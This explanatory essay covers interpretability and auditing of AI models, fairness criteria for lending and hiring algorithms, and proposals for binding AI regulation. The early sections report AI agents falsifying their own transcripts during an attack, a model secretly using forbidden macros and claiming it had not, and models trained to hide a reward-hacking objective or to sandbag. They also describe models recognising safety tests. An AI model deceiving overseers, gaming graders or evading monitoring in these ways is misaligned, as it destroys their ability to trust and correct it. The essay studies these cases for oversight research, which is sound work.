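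Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. It picks out concepts in a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes in the activations there would affect later results, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readings by discarding groups of activations that mostly added noise. Anthropic claimed in the original research that some of the patterns are analogous to one prominent theory of conscious thought. Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that many people took this as a claim that Anthropic's models are conscious.

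The easiest evidence to get is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Anyone can read it to see the plan the model put into words. In its report on the July attack on Hugging Face, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and helped investigate the attack, found that the agents had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages.

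### Why advocates want to see inside

Amodei's essay is the best-known argument that the safety of advanced AI depends on interpretability tools. Language models are grown more than built, as Amodei puts it, borrowing a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. A developer therefore cannot rule out bad behaviour by inspecting the code.

The alternative is to test the model's behaviour, which Amodei argues is least reliable for the most serious risks. A model that deceives people may also deceive the people testing it. Amodei compares relying on its answers to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Users can also trick a model into giving dangerous help in a huge number of ways, and developers discover each trick only when someone tries it. If developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model had and how requests reached it, they might block whole classes of tricks at once. Opacity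 also keeps AI out of some useful work, such as assessing mortgages where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had found solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in a truly real-world setting, partly because nobody could see a model planning either. Investigators have since had real misconduct to explain in the Hugging Face attack. But Henry points out that METR could not run the main model involved, and that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions examining its activations. Investigators had to infer the model's motives mostly from what the agents wrote.

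Amodei expected reliable "brain scans" of advanced models to take five to ten years, but thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive sooner, in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. It also hopes to profit from this work, especially in industries that pay for explainable decisions.

Since then, the fallback of reading a model's written reasoning has become less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it.

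### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive to test whether investigators could uncover it. A "red team" built the model, and several "blue teams" tried to discover what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from a reward model, even where those scores were wrong. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The red team invented an academic paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that listed 52 errors supposedly common to all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about this paper, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was exploiting them. An investigator could easily notice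 chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, but to win, a team had to find the single objective behind dozens of such habits.

Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some made productive use of interpretability tools. This shows that people can find a well-hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped, since the teams also used other methods. A human team can also do the exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

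Anthropic therefore had AI agents repeat the search many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and the success rate rose to 42% when researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders helped only when researchers trained them on data that included the fake documents. The autoencoders may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching for those documents.

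In the 2026 version of the search, agents had neither the training data nor tools trained on it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents that could read activations as text found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. A success rate of 15% is low for a safety check, and the researchers had planted the objective themselves. But a real hidden objective might leave no trace in the training data, and this was the first good evidence that an investigator could find one without relying on that data.

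### Results on working models

Anthropic has also used the method on models it was preparing to release. Developers need to know whether a model recognises a safety test, because it might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, translated activations showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them, it was under 1%.

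Nobody can check these figures against a known right answer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that they moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, signs of recognition fell or stayed the same, and when they strengthened the internal activity associated with tests, the signs increased. The measure is useful for comparing one test with another, but 26% is not a precise estimate of how often the model recognised SWE-bench. The finding still matters to anyone who relies on system cards, because most of the results in them come from tests of this kind.

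Translated activations also exposed cheating. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning mentioned no motive, but the translated activations referred to misleading the grader. In a simpler experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number and included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, converted the edited text back into activations and inserted the difference into the model. It gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer.

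Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has reached a partly similar conclusion. Its paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest over sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. A red team trained five models, some to underperform unless given a password and others as decoys. The blue team had very little success identifying the sandbaggers by reading transcripts or prompting the models to confess. Simple classifiers that looked for signs of sandbagging in the models' activations did better, until the red team gave its models distracting habits such as switching languages. A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. Internal tools helped with some models, but the best methods only sent prompts and read the replies.

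Companies now use interpretability after real incidents too. In announcing that Anthropic's team would concentrate on safety work with nearer-term benefits, Lindsey writes that the team has invested heavily in investigating cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Continuous monitoring is harder, at least with translated activations, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation. Running it on every step of a long task would take too much compute.

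In 2025, Amodei did not yet want governments to make these examinations compulsory, because the methods were too immature to make clear what a law should require. The essay instead proposes that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. An outside checker would then know which tools a company had used, but would need access to the model to repeat the examination.

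Rudin's argument would be easier to turn into a rule. A law could require banks to use a readable model for loans unless an opaque one was more accurate by a stated margin. An inspector could run both models on the same past applications and compare their mistakes.

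## The case for fairness criteria

A loan model's overall error rate can hide large differences in error rates between groups of applicants. Advocates of fairness criteria want lenders to measure these differences and keep them within a stated limit. They argue that a number gives applicants, inspectors and courts something to test, which they seldom have when a loan officer decides by judgment.

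### Four ways to compare two groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves 50 people, of whom 45 would repay. In group B, 40 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 30 people, of whom 27 would repay. The share of each group that would repay, 60% in A and 40% in B, is its base rate. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate some of these figures.)

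| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of all applicants whom the lender approves | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate: share approved among those who would repay | 45/60 = 75% | 27/40 = 67.5% |
| False positive rate: share approved among those who would not repay | 5/40 = 12.5% | 3/60 = 5% |
| Precision: share who would repay among those approved | 45/50 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |

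Each criterion requires one or more of these measures to match across the groups. In the formulas below, P(approved | A) means the share of group A that the lender approves, and P(approved | would repay, A) means the share it approves among people in group A who would repay.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

This lender fails, with approval rates of 50% and 30%. Checking the criterion doesn't require knowing who repaid, so it is the easiest of the four to use. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could pass by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other. A perfect model would also fail, because it would approve exactly the people who would repay, who make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

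Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

The lender turns away 25% of the good borrowers in group A and 32.5% of those in group B, so it fails this test too, though by less. Equalized odds adds a second condition, that people who would not repay also have the same chance of approval in both groups:

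P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B)

Here the lender approves 12.5% of such people in group A and 5% in group B. A perfect model passes both tests, since it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else.

Predictive parity starts from the lender's decision and compares what happens afterwards:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

The lender passes, at 90% for both groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a stricter version that also compares the people refused. The lender would fail that version, because 15 of the 50 people refused in group A would have repaid (30%), against 13 of 70 in group B (about 19%).

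The lender can therefore call its model fair because approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay, but a good borrower in group B can object that she was less likely to be approved than a good borrower in group A. Researchers have proved that an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

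### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have applied a looser form of demographic parity to hiring since 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule covers employers, not lenders, but the same calculation gives the lender an impact ratio of 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6, well below 0.8. The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 40 people in group B, or by cutting its approvals in group A to 37, which would help no one in group B.

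A low ratio can start a legal case but does not decide it. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the usual steps. The worker had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

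The rule may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on unintentional discrimination in employment were unconstitutional. It objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent and press employers to take race into account. The office advises the federal government, but its opinions do not bind the courts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the guidelines, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review.

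### Comparing individuals

Group rates cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that two models can have identical group rates for different reasons. One lender might use the language that applicants speak at home as a stand-in for ethnicity, while another considers only their wealth. Someone who saw only the applicants' groups, scores and repayments could not tell the two lenders apart. Two further criteria therefore assess how a model treats each person.

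Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires similar treatment for similar people:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how much two applicants differ for the purpose of the loan, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest difference). *M*(*x*) gives the chances of each outcome for applicant *x*, and *D* is the gap between two applicants' chances. If *d* is 0.1 and one applicant has an 80% chance of approval, the other must have at least 70%. An ordinary cut-off can break this rule by approving everyone with 600 points and refusing everyone with 599. The hardest part is choosing *d*. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

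Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about someone would have been the same if she had belonged to another group. In simplified notation, Kusner and colleagues require that, for every possible decision *y*,

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*b*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

where *x* is her file, *a* is her real group and *Ŷ*(*b*) is the decision she would have received as a member of group *b*. It is not enough to change the group recorded in her file, because her group may have influenced other facts there. Suppose a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also tend to choose red cars, though they have no more accidents than anyone else, so they pay more for no good reason. Deleting race from the data leaves the overcharge in place. An insurer that knows race can treat a red car as weaker evidence of aggression in that group.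 The drawback is that the insurer needs a model of what causes what, and data alone usually cannot confirm that the model is right.

### Making a model meet a criterion

A developer can intervene at three stages. Before training, it can change the data, including the outcome that the model learns to predict. During training, it can add the criterion as a constraint. Training normally searches for the model with the lowest expected loss, a measure of how costly its mistakes are. A lender that wanted equal opportunity could narrow the search:

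minimise expected loss, subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ 0.02

TPR is the true positive rate, so the search would reject any model with a gap of more than 2 percentage points between the groups. Dwork and colleagues use the same approach for individual fairness, with a constraint for every pair of people.

The lender can keep the trained model and change only the cut-off. Suppose it used one cut-off for everyone and now lowers the cut-off for group B. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $2,000 on each default.

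| Target for group B's cut-off | Approved | Would repay | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Profit on group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off as group A | 30 | 27 | 67.5% | 5% | 90% | $21,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 35 | 30 | 75% | 8.3% | 85.7% | $20,000 |
| Four-fifths rule | 40 | 32 | 80% | 13.3% | 80% | $16,000 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 35 | 87.5% | 25% | 70% | $5,000 |

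In this example, equal opportunity costs the lender $1,000 and gets loans to three more good borrowers. Each further step reaches people less likely to repay, so it costs more. Equalized odds is harder to reach this way, because one cut-off per group can rarely match two rates at once. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. The lender sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, and approves people between the two with a fixed probability.

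They also estimated the costs using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They modelled a lender that profits from lending at any score where more than 82% of people avoid default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender could not benefit from its more accurate predictions for White applicants.

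Hardt and colleagues see part of this cost as an advantage. When a model predicts poorly for a small group, the good borrowers in that group normally bear the consequences, and they cannot improve the model. Equal opportunity makes the lender approve more people in the group despite the uncertainty and so take more losses, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

Separate cut-offs can give two applicants with the same score different answers because of their group. The law sometimes forbids this, as Loftus and colleagues point out in a paper included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender that can't use separate cut-offs would have to use one of the earlier stages, or look for information that predicts repayment better in both groups.

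### Testing people and testing software

The best argument for a numerical criterion is that bias in human decisions is hard to prove. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can give a plausible reason, and nobody can make him read the same application afresh with a different name on it. Researchers can compare averages across many employers, but this takes a lot of work. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names.

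An auditor with access to a hiring model can submit the same application twice, changing only the name. Gao and colleagues did this with 24,024 pairs of applications on each of fourteen language models. Another auditor can repeat the test, and an employer can use it to compare products before buying one. If the result is bad, the developer can change the model and run the test again.

Courts can use such numbers too, once a plaintiff's claims are allowed to proceed. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells widely used software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Gao and colleagues call it the first case to target algorithmic hiring decisions so broadly. The ruling does not decide whether the software was biased.

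Human decisions can also fail a numerical test, and the four-fifths rule applied to them long before employers used AI. Software mainly makes it easier to find the cause of a failure and check the fix. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criteria to find problems that need investigation, and caution that a model can meet the criteria without being fair. The best-known investigation of this kind examined a health algorithm that looked fair by one measure and badly biased by another.

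### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the health records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th.

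Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

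The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had medical costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced greater barriers to care. The score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, so an auditor who checked only cost would have found little wrong. The outcome that a fairness test uses therefore matters as much as its formula.

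The researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on almost 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the software's basic design but, before training, changed its prediction target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on past data, and the manufacturer had not yet put the change into use when the study appeared.

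Human review had done much less to correct the bias, removing only a small part of it even though the doctors could see information from patients' records. The full study, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, reports that 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

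The researchers could trace the cause because they had the software's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely have all of this data. The manufacturer cooperated voluntarily. A less willing company could have ignored the result unless a law required it to respond.

### Bias tests on current language models

A language model can judge job applications without having been trained for hiring, so past hiring data may not show how it will behave. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. For each field, they took 12 fictional files and gave each file 40 names that suggested the person's race and gender. The models rated the files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked people in groups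 of four.

Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting the data and adjusted their results for the number of comparisons, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, small enough to be chance. Ratings favoured Black applicants by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, but this too fell short of the standard they had set.

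The researchers planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings to find out how large a bias the study could miss. They measured a planted disparity of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.1 from zero. The study therefore gives good evidence against large biases of the kind it tested and weaker evidence against small ones. It cannot rule out bias triggered by dialect or photographs, because only the names varied, and it did not test any hiring product that companies use.

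The study also found that the design of a test can affect the result as much as an applicant's race. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the estimate was too uncertain to prove that it was larger. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other tests by varying the quality of the applications, and the models then volunteered that description only 2% of the time. A regulator that relied on the undisguised test could have certified a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

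Gao and colleagues found clearer differences between models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black names. Of the thirteen newer models, some showed no reliable gap and others favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. Developers may have overcorrected an earlier bias, although the study did not examine how they trained the models. An employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with one of the newer models could have reversed the bias in its screening without changing its instructions, and would have needed a new test to detect the change.

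## The case for enforceable standards

A company can publish its system's error rates, explain its decisions and compare its treatment of different groups without making the system safer or fairer. Four American legal scholars therefore argue for binding limits in *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025). They call a policy a half measure if it is too weak for the risks it addresses, often because it regulates only procedure or lacks enforcement. Their examples are transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics, and giving people more control over their data.

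Hartzog and colleagues argue that these measures are not enough on their own, which few people dispute. They also argue that the measures make stronger laws less likely, because lawmakers come to think they have done enough, but this is much harder to show.

### Why the other measures fall short

*Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency. The most serious is that disclosure changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. A restaurant with a bad hygiene grade loses customers, but prisoners cannot choose a different prison service when theirs publishes a high error rate for its risk-scoring software.

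Several other limits concern the reader. An organisation can hide a damaging fact by publishing too much other information with it. Individuals have to find the information, interpret it and compare it with alternatives that may not exist. Someone who reads a program's code may still not understand how officials use its results. Timing matters too, since a report written before launch cannot describe how the system behaves after an update, and one written after a wrongful arrest comes too late to prevent the arrest.

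Ananny and Crawford did not conclude that disclosure is useless. Drawing on their work, Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers should ask what they want people to see, how seeing it will help people understand the system, and how that understanding will lead to change. They think proposals too often skip the last question. Explanations can also fail to lead to change. A claimant may learn that a clerk's typing error stopped her benefits, but she needs a right of appeal to get the money back.

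Fairness criteria have a different problem, which is that they don't assess the system's purpose. A more accurate system can do more harm, as with the cameras that pick out a persecuted minority. Hartzog and colleagues' main example is facial recognition. While lawmakers and companies asked for transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent, companies collected images of faces from all over the web. Hartzog and colleagues wanted lawmakers to ask first whether such systems should exist at all. This objection is weaker for systems with a good purpose, such as software that looks for tumours. Most of the problem with that software is its errors, so comparing error rates across groups addresses much of the harm.

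Laws on bias can also require very little. California passed a law in 2023 that requires an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The inventory must describe the measures, "if any", in place to reduce risks such as bias, so an agency with no such measures can apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

Voluntary ethics has the plainest weakness, because a company decides whether to punish itself. Hartzog and colleagues say that companies readily give up practices outside their business model but stay silent about dubious ones that make money. They cite press reports that IBM built a video surveillance programme for the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte and that Google worked on a censored search engine, though both companies had publicly committed to AI ethics.

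In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt explained why principles work better in medicine than in AI development. Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put it first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long professional history and settled ideas of what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many fields and have no single profession.

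Mittelstadt's other two differences concern how principles are applied and enforced. Hospitals have ethics committees and decades of past cases to guide them, but an engineer told to be "fair" may not know which of several conflicting formulas to use. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit, while a developer who ignores a company's AI principles usually risks neither. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. The comparison supports enforceable standards because medical principles depend partly on the law behind them.

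Giving people control over their data often means asking for their consent. Hartzog and colleagues argue that people can only choose among the options a company offers, and that the company can design those options to get the answer it wants. They favor protections that apply regardless of what people choose.

Many supporters of disclosure and fairness tests concede that neither is enough alone, but that doesn't mean AI needs new rules of its own. Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for new technologies have repeatedly protected established companies and replaced long-standing legal principles with brittle rules. Hartzog and colleagues partly share his preference for broad principles. They point out that American consumer protection law, which dates from 1914, has handled problems its drafters could not have imagined, such as weak data security.

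### Do half measures keep stronger laws away?

The academic Ben Wagner described the use of ethics boards and charters to avoid regulation as "ethics washing". When critics find a harm, a company can point to its board as proof that it is acting, even if the board has no power to change anything. Legislators can do something similar by appointing a committee. Hartzog and colleagues count dozens of American bills in 2024 that would have created AI commissions or task forces.

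Their main precedent is privacy. American lawmakers have relied on notices and consent boxes for about 25 years, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. That is what the theory predicts, but the notices may not have caused the delay, since legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

Cigarette labelling is a clearer case of a weak disclosure law directly displacing stronger remedies. In 1965, Congress required a health warning on every packet and barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement there. Tobacco companies later used a revised version of the law as a defence in court, and in 1992 the Supreme Court agreed that it blocked some claims by smokers that the companies had failed to warn them.

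Stricter rules followed other disclosure laws too. Congress made banks publish data on their mortgage lending in 1975, and two years later told regulators to assess whether banks were meeting the credit needs of their local communities. American food labels have had to list trans fat since 2006, and in 2015 regulators moved to remove its main artificial source from food. Officials also used the toxic pollution figures described earlier to justify tighter controls.

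In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called them ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", including one against scoring citizens' behaviour, but other members objected, and the final text referred only to "critical concerns". Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring and cites the 2019 guidelines in its preamble. The guidelines did not prevent a ban, though nobody knows whether one would have come sooner without them.

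Committees can lead to binding proposals. In Connecticut, for example, a working group helped produce Senate Bill 2, which would have imposed legal duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this success but consider it an exception.

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often weak measures delay strong ones, but they do suggest that the risk depends on how a law is written. Congress wrote the cigarette law to block other rules, while the mortgage and food laws left regulators free to go further. The claim that weak measures displace strong ones is therefore strongest for weak laws that override other laws or protect companies from lawsuits, and it remains unproven for disclosure in general.

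### What binding rules would require

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and earns more the longer people talk to it. Its engineers find that lonely users stay online if the chatbot pleads with them not to leave. A disclosure law might make the company publish the average length of a conversation, while the rules Hartzog and colleagues propose could stop the pleading.

A duty of loyalty would forbid the company to profit at the expense of people who trust it. The idea comes from the law on relationships such as that between lawyer and client. Hartzog and colleagues would start with a general ban on serious conflicts with users' best interests, then add specific rules for the riskiest situations. A 2023 Senate bill contains such a ban, covering both the use of personal data and the design of technology. Under such a law, the company could not exploit a user's loneliness even if he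 had ticked a consent box. The duty might also help him in court, because betraying someone's trust can count as an injury in itself, and American judges have dismissed many privacy cases in which the plaintiff could not show a concrete injury.

A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions against harm, even when it gains nothing from them. For example, it might have to test how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. Connecticut's bill, which passed the state Senate in April 2024 but died under threat of a veto, contained a narrower duty to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. A court would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it had completed the required assessments, notices and other steps, unless someone proved otherwise. Without close scrutiny of those assessments, that presumption could let a company satisfy the duty with paperwork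 alone.

Design rules are more specific. A legislature could limit the data that the chatbot collects or ban manipulative messages when a user tries to log off, and an inspector could check the second rule by trying to log off. Hartzog and colleagues would also hold companies responsible for supplying the means of someone else's wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Kochava, which sold precise location data, arguing that buyers could use the data to follow people to sensitive places. In 2023 a judge found the theory plausible but held that the agency had not alleged that consumers were suffering harm as a result or were likely to.

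Prohibitions rule out a practice no matter how carefully a company carries it out. Hartzog and colleagues would ban emotion recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, unconstrained facial recognition, and fully automated hiring and firing. The companion company could no longer use software to judge a user's mood from his voice. The employer in the earlier examples could still rank applicants by computer, but would need a person to make the hiring decision.

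A licensing system would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its chatbot was acceptably safe before selling it, much as a drug maker does. Under most laws, a regulator or victim has to show that a product caused harm. Hartzog and colleagues say licensing could be a powerful correction to harmful business models, though they do not endorse requiring a licence for every AI system.

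Liability applies after something goes wrong. A family could sue if the chatbot encouraged a relative to harm himself, and the prospect of damages would give the company a reason to prevent such harm. Private lawsuits also reduce the law's dependence on regulators, who may lack the staff or political support to act. Hartzog and colleagues also want well-funded regulators and consequences for individual executives. After a data security failure at Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, the Federal Trade Commission placed continuing obligations on its chief executive as well as the company.

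### The laboratories ask for limits

In 2026, leading AI developers began asking for some of these rules themselves. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September. Anthropic's chief executive then set out proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. A year earlier, he had thought it too soon even to make interpretability tests compulsory. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the main terms:

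- Risk assessments: a company would assess a new frontier model when it started training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing: government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
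- Embedded evaluators: outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit: companies could not let AI improve itself without human involvement. They might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.
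- Pacing: legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He still believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices help it recruit staff and its rivals copy them. But as Stanton reports, he now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. This argument applies even if companies are sincere about ethics, since a careful developer may want to slow down and still fear that a less careful one will overtake it.

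The plan has most of what an enforceable standard needs: duties, outside checkers with access, and a government that can stop a project. Its threshold is vaguer, since people can disagree widely about which risks are "unacceptable".

It also covers only some of the harms. Amodei is mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by the most capable models, and none of his five principles would help a job applicant whom a biased program had ranked too low. Hartzog and colleagues call the question of human extinction a red herring that distracts from harms people already suffer.

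### The charge of regulatory capture

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may use those rules to keep out smaller rivals. If testing and evaluators cost $30 million a year, compliance would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in revenue, but half at a challenger with $60 million. Rules limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but not one trying to become a frontier developer.

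Amodei's plan could also restrain Anthropic. A compulsory wait would first affect the company with the most capable model and give its rivals time to catch up. A limit on the whole industry's progress could instead preserve the leader's advantage. The result would depend on details that Amodei has not settled.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about who writes it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that a race between a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

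A leaked draft bill gave critics more detail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic had circulated the bill to lawmakers before Amodei's November essay. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

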